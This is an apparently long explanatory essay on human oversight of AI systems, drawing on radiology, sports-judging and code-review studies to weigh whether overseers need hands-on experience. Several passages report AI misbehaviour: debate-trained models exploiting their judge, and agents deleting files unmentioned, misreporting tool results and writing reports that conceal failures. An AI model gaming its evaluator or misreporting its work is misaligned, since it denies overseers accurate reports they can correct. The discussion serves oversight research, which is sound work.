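Researchers have since trained models through debate as well. Carro and colleagues describe two results from 2026. In one, models trained through debate gamed the reward less than models trained with a standard method that uses AI feedback. In the other, debate training improved models' mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### What is left for the overseer

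An overseer who uses an AI checker still needs a reason to trust it. Suppose the hospital's first system misses 40 of 1,000 bleeds, and a second system is just as accurate. If their misses are unrelated, the second will catch all but one or two of those 40. If they were trained on similar scans and miss the same kinds of bleed, the second could miss all 40 too. The officer can't tell which case applies from each system's accuracy, or from the fact that they usually agree.

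He can find out by testing the second system on old scans from patients who turned out to have a bleed, including some that the first system missed. He only has to compare its answers with the record of what happened to each patient and count the matches. But surgeons and radiologists established those diagnoses, and somebody who knows the work should choose scans that represent the mistakes the first system makes in practice. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT, for instance, were quite different from the ones models make naturally.

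The overseer, or someone with authority over the system, must also decide what the checker should look for and how many false alarms to accept. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* argues that people must still provide the basis for such value judgements, particularly in unfamiliar situations where an AI system can't reliably tell what people want. These choices, like those about the first system's false alarms, aren't only for radiologists to make.

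When the two systems disagree about a scan, the officer needs the radiologist again, unless the disagreement depends on something he can check, such as a density figure. So with AI assistance, not every overseer has to have practical experience, but the hospital still needs people who do to diagnose the test cases and settle disputes.

Where AI systems outperform every practitioner, no radiologist can settle a dispute between them. An overseer can still test an AI checker with planted errors, because a person who removes one line from a working program knows what is wrong with it, even if nobody could find the gap among a million other lines. But the program must have worked to begin with, and the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Practical experience helps people think of realistic errors, though it helps less as the system's work moves beyond anything they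 have done.

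## The case that overseeing AI is a skill of its own

The hospital's radiologist learned her job by reading scans, and the safety officer may have learned his by managing people who treat patients. Neither job taught them to catch the errors of a machine that is right 95 times in 100. People who regard this as a separate skill point out that watching for rare failures is different from doing the work, and that AI systems make mistakes that people don't. They add that practitioners, like novices, tend to trust machines too much.

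### Watching instead of doing

A radiologist who reads scans herself has to reach a conclusion about each one, while the overseer of a reliable system mostly confirms that nothing is wrong. Gaube and colleagues, like Bainbridge, think people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Employers can make this worse with productivity targets that reward staff for accepting the AI system's output quickly.

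People asked to oversee work they know how to do may just do it again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check the points for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the system was weak and looking there for points it shouldn't have awarded, or about concentrating on borderline cases. Both approaches require deciding where to look, which someone who grades every test doesn't have to do. These are participants' impressions, though, so the approaches they liked may not catch the most errors.

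### Mistakes that people don't make

Someone who manages people learns to notice when an employee is hesitant, rushed or out of their depth. An AI system may give no such signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, describes how AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can fail. An agent may try to use a software tool that doesn't exist, misreport what a real tool returned, delete files without mentioning it or write a report that conceals a failure. The paper also cites research in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A manager who is used to trusting clear, well-sourced reports could easily do the same.

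A practitioner has the different problem of knowing when to trust her own judgement over the machine's. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay on whether oversight reduces risk, describes a hypothetical hospital tool called DocBot that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly. The doctors who oversee it get 80 percent right. These figures don't show how often the doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

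As with the experts on GPQA, a doctor who always followed her own judgement would make the results worse, with 200 errors among 1,000 patients instead of DocBot's 100.

Suppose she learns that half of DocBot's 100 errors come from 100 patients whose scans are blurred. She relies on her own reading for those patients and accepts DocBot's answer for everyone else. If she still gets 80 percent of the blurred scans right, she makes 20 errors where DocBot made 50, and the total falls from 100 to 70. The improvement comes from knowing where DocBot fails, not from reading scans any better, and she couldn't have learned where it fails by reading scans without it.

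### Automation bias and complacency

Complacency means monitoring or checking an automated system too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without using other available evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A radiologist would make an omission error if she overlooked a bleed because the system hadn't flagged the scan, and a commission error if she accepted its classification of a calcium deposit as a bleed.

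In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that people become complacent when they have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Experts and novices are both prone to this, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias also affects both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

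This counts against the idea that having done the work keeps an overseer from trusting the machine too much. But one group could still show the bias less than the other, so only studies that compare their errors can show whether experience helps. The review is also a problem for people who want to train specialists in overseeing AI, since it suggests that training won't prevent the bias either.

Mitchell and colleagues think experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. A practitioner may not notice that she has moved beyond where her experience helps.

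### Training people on a system's failures

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin tested whether people check a machine more carefully once they have seen it fail. In one experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair.

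The students first practised finding and fixing faults by hand. In a second session they practised with the aid, and the researchers warned them all that it could fail and that they should check it. The aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

The real test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent, so the first group seems to have learned more from missing the earlier fault than from the warning.

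The aid misdiagnosed the last fault. About three-quarters of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and those who had seen the aid miss faults did no better than the others. Their experience had made them check the spacecraft more often while the aid was silent, but not check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

An earlier experiment by Manzey's group had found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look any harder when the aid raised no alarm. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function. A trainee who has seen the hospital's system mistake calcium for blood might check the patches it flags more carefully but still ignore the scans it doesn't flag. To prepare her for missed bleeds, the hospital would have to include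 examples of them in her training.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students in a larger experiment with the same simulation, reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010). At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis earlier.

The researchers expected carelessness to grow over time. Because the aid is usually right, an operator who checks less will usually suffer no harm, and so has a reason to check even less next time. But students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than students who had seen five. The habit may take longer than two hours in a laboratory to form, and an overseer's job can last for years.

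Six of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis hadn't looked at some of the evidence against it. Four others had opened every relevant display but seemed to have taken in little or nothing, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". A hospital that judged its overseers by which images they opened would count people like these four as careful.

All these students could diagnose faults by hand, and those in the larger experiment had to pass a test of this before taking part. Being able to do the task didn't make them check the aid, which supports the view that overseeing is a separate skill. But they had only a few hours of practice, so the experiments don't show how a veteran would behave.

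The two experiments also don't show that training on failures can replace practical experience. The students who learned to distrust the aid could act on that distrust because they already knew how to find a fault without it. Neither experiment tested the same training on people who couldn't do the task, and a hospital would need that result before relying on a safety officer trained this way.

### Oversight experts

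Faas and colleagues, who include the psychologist Markus Langer, distinguish domain experts, who have the background to judge an AI system's outputs, from "oversight experts", who are trained to detect AI failures. The safety officer could become an oversight expert without becoming a radiologist.

According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires an overseer to have the right information, notice the important signals in it and interpret them correctly. An oversight expert might know that the system becomes less reliable when a hospital buys a new scanner, ask for its results to be broken down by scanner and notice that one machine produces far more alerts than the others. But somebody has to look at the scans to find out whether the extra alerts are mistakes, or are correct because that scanner serves the emergency department, where more patients have bleeds.

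A hospital could appoint one overseer of each kind, like the radiologist and the safety officer in the example. However, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system used in hiring, they found that two official overseers could each leave the responsibility to the other. The hospital would therefore have to specify who acts when the alert rate jumps, as well as who watches it.

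### Whether anyone can provide the protection

Some researchers doubt that either kind of expert can do what the rules require. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and help vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms cause. If he is right, replacing one kind of overseer with another may only make a flawed policy look better.

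Oversight can also give a false sense of security to the people it is supposed to protect. According to In-Mind, studies increasingly find that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, and even a purely symbolic human role can make AI decisions feel more familiar. A doctor's approval could therefore make patients trust DocBot more without making its diagnoses more accurate.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public approved the justification in a democratic review. Under such a rule, a public hospital would have to show in advance that its radiologists catch enough of the system's mistakes.

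Mitchell and colleagues would keep the human overseer but want developers and employers to do much more of the work. They share Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users of AI agents have to approve so many steps that they stop paying attention to them. If developers then treat these approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

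Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers make an agent stop before any step with serious consequences, or ask the overseer to record a judgement before seeing the agent's. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks and bar them from overseeing work they would benefit from approving. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give overseers who miss them a break or more training. Many of these measures would still work when an overseer's judgement is failing, unlike a warning to "check the output carefully". But monitoring staff in this way is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employers could misuse the results to evaluate performance.

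The Berlin experiments support part of the sceptics' case. Most students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, and many policies amount to little more than such a warning. But most students who had already seen the aid miss faults caught that fault, so people can sometimes oversee machines. Hospitals therefore have good reason to follow Green's advice and measure how well their own overseers do.

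### The practitioner's reply

Practitioners can reply that knowing how AI systems fail doesn't tell an overseer what the right output was. In the DocBot example, knowing about the blurred scans reduced errors only because the doctor could read those scans better than DocBot. An oversight expert with the same knowledge could set aside the same 100 patients but couldn't diagnose them any better than DocBot. Mitchell and colleagues accept this point. They think an overseer needs solid knowledge of the task to intervene in a fast-changing system or take over when it fails, and like Bainbridge, they recommend regular practice without automation.

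The reply also applies to institutional safeguards, because a hospital can test its overseers only on scans that somebody has already diagnosed correctly. Somebody still needs this knowledge when the main safeguard is the institution instead of the individual, although who needs it and when will change.

Still, an oversight expert can save the doctor a lot of work. If he sends her only the 100 blurred scans, she doesn't have to read all 1,000.

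## Whether doing a task makes people better judges of it

A hospital's radiologist can diagnose blurred scans that its safety officer can't. Practitioners attribute this to the radiologist's experience doing the work, but she has also looked at many thousands more scans than the officer has. If she learned by looking at scans, he could learn the same thing without ever being responsible for a patient.

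Researchers have separated doing from watching mainly in sport, where plenty of people watch a game for years without playing it.

### Predicting free throws

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) showed 30 men films of free throws and stopped each film at one of ten points. The earliest point was well before the ball left the shooter's hand, and the latest was when the ball was close to the basket. After each film, the men pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

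Ten of the men played in Italy's professional league and ten were students who had never played. Players have seen far more basketball than such students, so comparing the two groups couldn't show whether playing or watching made the difference. So the other ten men chosen were coaches and sports journalists, who watched about eight hours of basketball a week, roughly as much as the players. If watching were enough, they should have predicted as well as the players.

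| Percent of answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7 | 3.8 | 29.5 |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8 | 16.9 | 39.3 |
| Students | 40.4 | 10.2 | 49.4 |

When the players gave a definite answer, they were right 95 percent of the time. The coaches and journalists were right 72 percent of the time and the students 80 percent, though the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Their experience of watching may have made the coaches and journalists more willing to give a definite answer, but it didn't make them more accurate.

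The players' lead was largest while the ball was still in the shooter's hands, so they were probably judging from his body. At the moment of release, the only joint angle that differed between good and bad shots was the little finger's. In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement and recorded how strongly the viewers' muscles responded. At the moment of release, a hand muscle responded more strongly to shots that were about to miss, but only in the players. The researchers concluded that "seeing without doing is not enough to achieve excellence."

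But the coaches had played too, and had stopped about nine years earlier on average. At least half of the "watchers" were therefore former players, and Aglioti and colleagues give no separate scores for the journalists. The experiment is better evidence that current professional players can judge a throw than that people who have never played can't. For a hospital, it counts against relying on a long-retired radiologist about as much as against relying on the safety officer.

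The films have a weakness too, because someone with a good eye for the details of a throw could have recognised one whose ending he had already seen. There were only 12 throws, and each man saw every one ten times, cut at different points and in random order.

### Expecting the ball to go in

Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, ran a similar test on 88 men and found much less advantage for players. The test used 40 throws and didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. Overall, college players did no better than recreational players or non-athletes. They outscored the non-athletes only when the ball was already approaching the basket, by 71 to 59 percent.

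The players did better on shots that went in, predicting 69 percent correctly compared with 60 percent for the non-athletes. On shots that missed, the players got 42 percent right and the non-athletes 48 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A person who says "in" more often will produce this pattern without being any better at judging a throw.

A follow-up study, *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* (Li and Feng, 2021), confirmed the suspicion. It tested 22 college players and 20 non-athletes and stopped some films very early. Here a miss is treated as the error that an overseer has to flag, and only throws that the shooter was trying to score are counted. At the earliest stopping point, the players flagged 20 percent of the misses and 21 percent of the successful shots, so their answers didn't help to tell the two apart. The non-athletes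 did hardly better, flagging 40 percent of the misses and 35 percent of the successful shots. Across all the throws, the two groups didn't differ reliably in their ability to tell hits from misses, but they did differ in how readily they expected a hit.

Players have the same bias about their own shots. In *Outcome prediction abilities of basketball players shooting free throws*, Junge-Bornholt, Wachsmann and colleagues (2025) had 19 experienced players take 500 free throws each. On every second throw, goggles blocked the player's view as the ball left the hand, headphones played white noise, and the player called "hit" or "miss". The players did better than chance, so they could partly tell the outcome from the throw itself. But they leaned towards "hit", and they said it faster and louder than "miss".

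Li and Feng suggest that players look for success because they are eager to win. If so, the bias comes from wanting the ball to go in, and it might not affect someone who is paid to find faults, though it might well affect a programmer who wants the code to work. An overseer with this bias would raise few false alarms but miss most errors.

### Gymnastics judges

Gymnastics judges are closer to overseers than people who predict throws are, since they watch someone else's finished performance and mark down its faults.

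In 2012 Alexandra Pizzera, of the German Sport University Cologne, had 58 judges score videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. She compared their scores with reference scores that drew on detailed video analysis and on expert judges who could use slow motion. *The role of embodied cognition in sports officiating* (Pizzera, 2015) reports that judges who could do the skill themselves came closer to the reference scores than those who couldn't. This ability accounted for 26 percent of the variation in the judges' accuracy. How long they had judged, watched or done gymnastics in general didn't help explain the rest.

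That strongly supports the case for practitioners, because everyone in the experiment was a judge and only some could do the move. It also suggests that the experience has to be very specific, since years of gymnastics didn't help with judging this move unless they had included it. Still, Pizzera didn't assign who could do the move, and judges who can still perform on a beam may differ from the others in ways she didn't measure.

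Six years later, Pizzera, Möller and Plessner got a different answer. In *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), 35 judges scored videos of 21 gymnasts on the vault. Judges with a higher licence were more accurate, but judges who could do the vault were no more accurate than those who couldn't.

The researchers also tracked the judges' eyes. Those who could do the vault looked in much the same places as the highly licensed judges, but paid more attention to the gymnast's feet. So doing the vault may have taught them where to look without improving their scoring.

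The two experiments conflict over judging experience as well as over doing the move, though holding a licence isn't the same as having judged for years. With only 35 judges to divide into groups, the later experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from doing the vault. It doesn't cancel out the 2012 result, but it does make that result less secure.

Other studies don't settle whether experience of doing a task matters more than experience of judging it. Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making*, compared 23 international judges of aerobic gymnastics, who had an average of 14.5 years' judging experience, with 26 national judges, who had two. The international judges were more accurate, but they were also 14 years older. In figure skating, however, *Action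 Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* reports that judges scored jumps no more accurately than skaters did. Everyone in that study had experience of the jump they were scoring, so experience of judging seems to have added little to their accuracy.

*Judging Performance in Gymnastics*, by Heinen, Vinken and Velentzas, comes closest to comparing practitioners with outside supervisors. One group was 23 licensed judges who had done some basic gymnastics but had never been able to do a handspring on the vault. The other was 23 sports students who could do the handspring but had never judged. Both groups scored the same 20 vaults on a scale from 0 to 8.

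The students gave about one point less on average than the judges but put the vaults in nearly the same order (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical). The two groups seem to have used different criteria. The judges' scores followed specific measurements that the rules mention, such as the gymnast's speed at take-off and the angle of her body when her hands touched the vault, while the students' scores depended more on how closely the whole movement resembled a model handspring.

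Heinen and colleagues conclude that experience of either vaulting or judging can be enough, but they acknowledge that they didn't test anyone who had neither. People who had never vaulted or judged might have ranked the vaults in much the same order, since a bad fall is obvious to anybody. The experiment also measured whether the groups agreed with each other, which doesn't show that either group was right.

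Mack, Schmidt and Heinen (2021), in *The relationship between the perceived movement quality and the kinematic pattern*, included novices when they compared how people grouped gymnastics skills by quality. People with experience of watching gymnastics grouped the skills similarly to people who had done it, but also similarly to novices. So if a hospital finds that its safety officer agrees with its radiologists on most scans, it should also check how often a novice, such as a receptionist, would agree with the radiologists.

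### Referees and football fans

Whether playing a sport makes people better judges of it may depend on the sport. Pizzera and Raab studied 370 officials from four sports in Germany and related their performance to their years of officiating, playing and watching. Years of officiating best predicted performance in handball, ice hockey and trampoline. Years as an athlete also helped predict performance in ice hockey and trampoline. For football referees, the best predictor was how long they had watched football as spectators.

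These are correlations, and the study measured performance with written exams and ratings by observers and coaches. An official could do well on both and still miss fouls. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that one rule holds for every kind of work.

Pizzera describes a cleaner comparison from football, where referees have to decide whether a player was fouled or dived. Renden and colleagues tested referees, skilled players, fans who used wheelchairs and people who knew little about football. They included the wheelchair users to separate watching from playing, which Aglioti's comparison with coaches couldn't do. Referees and players judged most accurately, while the fans did no better than the novices.

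This seems to count against Collins's example of a wheelchair user who understands tennis as well as a player does, though his imitation games tested only conversation. A fan might discuss diving well and still fail to see it at full speed. For an overseer, being able to see what happened matters more than being able to discuss it, at least when the evidence is a picture rather than an argument.

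### Giving people the experience

All these studies compare people who had already chosen to play, judge or watch. To find out whether doing a task *causes* better judgement, researchers have to give the experience to people who lack it.

*Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations* (Raab and Araújo, 2019) describes a 2006 experiment by Casile and Giese in which blindfolded participants learned to walk with their arms swinging out of their normal rhythm. Afterwards they were better at recognising this walk in films that showed only moving points of light, and those who had learned it best also recognised it best. Since they never saw the movement while learning it, doing it improved their recognition without any help from watching.

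A more realistic experiment had weaker results. Pizzera and Raab had football players spend six weeks practising how to fake a foul, while a second group watched them and a third did neither. All three groups then judged films of doubtful fouls. The practice made no difference at first, but the players who had practised faking were more accurate in a later test. In her review, Pizzera reports this delayed benefit but later cites the same experiment as a case in which practice didn't help, so it is weak evidence either way.

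### Reviewing code that someone else wrote

Code review is the closest equivalent in which physical ability doesn't matter. Before a company adds a change to its software, other programmers read the change and comment on it. Only some of them have worked on that part of the software.

Bosu, Greiler and Bird studied 1.5 million code review comments at Microsoft for *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*. They interviewed programmers about which comments on their own code had been useful, then built a program to classify the rest. The share of useful comments rose steeply during a reviewer's first year at the company and then levelled off. New employees could presumably program when they arrived, so a lot of what they learned that year must have been about Microsoft's code and habits.

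When reviewers had no earlier contact with a part of the code, the programmers who wrote it found only about a third of the reviewers' comments useful. But reviewers learned a good deal by reviewing the same part a few times, even if they had written none of it.

Researchers disagree about whether having written the code helps a reviewer. *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience* (2018) found that the usefulness of comments differed between reviewers who had written code in the system and those who hadn't. Turzo and Bosu found no significant link between usefulness and having written or reviewed the files in question, but they did find one between usefulness and the reviewer's general coding experience.

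Those last two results are the opposite of Pizzera's on the balance beam, where only experience with the specific skill mattered. They fit the idea that a good programmer can understand an unfamiliar file by reading it. They don't help the safety officer's case, because a reviewer who never wrote this file has still written plenty of others. None of these studies included reviewers who couldn't program.

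"Useful" also means that the person who wrote the code considered the comment useful. The programmers whom Bosu and colleagues interviewed valued comments that pointed out faults, but most comments had nothing to do with whether the code worked. A programmer may also dismiss a correct warning because she doesn't understand it. The studies are therefore better evidence of who gives welcome advice than of who catches the most bugs.

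### Bosses who have done the job

Many organisations have to decide whether a supervisor must have done the work when they choose managers. In *Credible*, Amanda Goodall, a professor of leadership at Bayes Business School in London, argues that they should choose people who have mastered the organisation's core work. She reports that American hospitals run by physicians outperform those run by general managers, and that basketball coaches who were outstanding players led their teams to greater success. She reports similar results for Formula 1 teams, universities and technology companies.

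Her research on line managers concerns morale. She found that a person's immediate boss had the largest effect on job satisfaction, and that having an expert boss mattered twice as much as earnings. She defines an expert boss as one who really understands the employee's job, which an outsider could conceivably do.

None of this measures how accurately the boss judges anyone's work. Goodall thinks expert bosses succeed partly because they give informed feedback and set suitable goals, both of which require judgement. But she also thinks they attract good recruits and earn trust, and an AI system doesn't work harder because its overseer is respected. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if successful hospitals find it easier to recruit physicians as leaders, or if the best teams can hire the most famous former players.

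Goodall's star basketball players made better coaches, even long after they had stopped playing. Aglioti's coaches, tested together with the journalists, were no better than students at predicting free throws. These findings can both be true because coaches don't win games by predicting shots. Similarly, a former radiologist might run an excellent oversight team but no longer be the right person to check the scans.

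### From bodies to text, code and images

How far the sports results apply to AI depends on why doing a movement helps people judge it. Many researchers in this field think the brain uses a shared code for making a movement and seeing it, so a gymnast watching a handspring draws on her own memory of doing one. If that is the whole explanation, there is little reason to expect the same benefit from having written contracts or computer programs.

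Raab and Araújo offer a rival explanation of Pizzera's beam experiment, in which doing the skill may train people to notice the features that matter, without their judgement relying on a memory of the movement. This explanation could apply to any kind of work, because writing code also teaches people which details cause trouble. But it weakens the claim that people must do a task to judge it well, since studying old cases with known answers might direct their attention to the right features just as effectively.

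Either explanation works best when the overseer and the performer are alike. The basketball players could judge a shot from the shooter's little finger because their own fingers had moved the same way when they missed. An AI system may not resemble its overseer in this way, which also limits Ryle's argument about the chess spectator.

The players' advantage in Aglioti's experiment also disappeared once the ball was about to reach the basket. So experience should matter more when problems may appear years later than when the overseer can already see the result, as with the factors of RSA-896.

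The comparison with sport can mislead when applied to scans. A radiologist's work is judging images, so she is more like a gymnastics judge than a gymnast. The evidence about licences and years of judging therefore applies to her more directly than the evidence about who can do the move. The evidence about licences and experience favours her over an untrained safety officer, but it also suggests that he could improve by practising judging.

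Writing code and reviewing it are different activities, so it is an open question whether writing code makes people better reviewers. Testing this with an experiment like Heinen's would require people who have judged programs for years but never written one. Hardly any such people have existed, because companies have always had programmers do the reviewing. The non-technical staff at Anthropic who debug with Claude Code may be among the first.

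## Which errors practitioners and outsiders catch in AI work

Researchers have tested, mostly in medicine, how well people with different amounts of experience notice an AI system's errors. Many report only how accurate each person was with the system's help. To choose between two overseers, a hospital also needs to know what share of the system's errors each one catches and how often each one flags correct output as wrong.

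### Comparing two overseers

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two overseers check them all.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 25 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 25 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |

A misses 15 fewer errors than B but raises 76 more false alarms. A is the better choice if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm (76 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.1). If a false alarm takes five minutes of a radiologist's time and a missed error can leave a bleed untreated, the hospital should choose A. A shop that checks AI-written product descriptions might prefer B, since a clumsy sentence does little harm and somebody has to deal with every flag.

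The choice between A and B also depends on what happens to the answers they flag. If they could overrule the system's yes-or-no answers instead of referring them, A would leave 105 wrong answers and B would leave 44, compared with 50 for the system alone. So A could be very useful in a hospital that sends flagged scans to a radiologist, but harmful in one where A makes the final decision.

As the system improves, A raises more extra false alarms for each extra error caught. With only 5 errors in 1,000 outputs, A would catch 1.5 more than B on average and raise about 80 more false alarms. A missed error would have to be about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify choosing A.

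A looks like the more perceptive of the two, but that is mostly an illusion. Signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied to the oversight of AI, separates a person's sensitivity from their threshold. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the threshold is how much evidence the person wants before raising a flag. The usual measure of sensitivity is

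d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 80 percent becomes 0.84. This gives 2.12 for A and 2.05 for B, which is almost no difference. A just flags more readily. The hospital might get A's results from B by asking B to flag anything doubtful, which is much cheaper than recruiting somebody new.

The best threshold for flagging an output depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, M the harm from missing an error and F the harm from a false alarm. Flagging is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F ÷ (F + M). If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the overseer should flag anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong, including many outputs that most people would call probably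 fine. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a framework for testing how well people work with AI, also tie the best threshold to the harm from each mistake. The safety officer could help to set this threshold without being able to read a scan, but only a radiologist can estimate p for a particular patient.

Experienced people don't necessarily choose deliberately how much evidence they require. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI tool can shift this threshold, and that expertise in the field doesn't protect against the shift. A radiologist who catches few errors may therefore have a good eye but use a tool whose design makes her less likely to object.

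Researchers don't all count the same thing, so published figures also need careful reading. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a "hit" and accepting incorrect advice as a "false alarm", so a high false alarm rate there means that people missed many of the AI's errors.

### Radiologists and earlier AI systems

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience helps radiologists resist a wrong suggestion. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

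| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones. They weren't just quicker to disagree, because all three groups departed from about a fifth of the right suggestions. The inexperienced group corrected 20 percent of the wrong suggestions and departed from 20 percent of the right ones, so a disagreement from one of them was little help in finding the errors. (They may have rejected some other wrong suggestions but replaced them with a different wrong rating.)

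Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. Also, every reading came with a suggestion, so some of those 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without one.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a real AI product, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. Three inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these spots as certainly clear of an aneurysm when they worked alone, but only 23 percent after seeing the software's marks. Three very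 experienced readers gave that rating to 63 percent of the spots both times.

The inexperienced readers, whom the software misled most, also gained the most from it. They found 69 percent of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software. The very experienced readers had little to gain, since they already found 94 percent without it.

This may explain a result that seems to contradict Dratsch's. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, had 140 radiologists estimate the chance of various conditions on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. Some did better with the AI and others did worse, but neither years of experience, specialising in chest images, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted who would gain. When the researchers combined all three to forecast each radiologist's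 gain, those with higher forecasts gained slightly less.

Yu and colleagues' result shows that a hospital can't choose its overseers by years of service and expect AI assistance to help them most. The AI's own errors mattered more than years of service, since inaccurate predictions made radiologists worse overall. Veterans and novices may still catch different errors, because the study measured the overall change in accuracy. A novice who gains more from right predictions and loses more to wrong ones could end up with the same change as a veteran.

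The study also showed that chance can distort comparisons between overseers. A person who does badly on a scan through bad luck will usually do better on the second attempt, with or without help. This can make weaker radiologists seem to gain most from the AI, as they did at first. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and gains on another, that pattern was no longer reliable.

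These experiments are dated in one respect, because their systems marked a spot, suggested a category or gave a probability without arguing for it. A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) is the largest comparison of lay people and doctors. In it, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was correct on ten of them. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

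The lay participants were right about 70 percent of the time on their own. Seeing the AI's answer with a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. Without an explanation, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss 14.6. If the effects of written explanations stayed the same, lay people would be more accurate with the AI than without it as long as it was right more than about 61 percent of the time. But an overseer is there for the cases where the AI is wrong, and in those cases the explanations made people less accurate.

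Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, and wrong AI advice hardly affected their accuracy. This is weaker evidence for practitioners than it seems, because the doctors had a much harder task. They had to name the skin disease instead of choosing between two options, and without the AI their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points.

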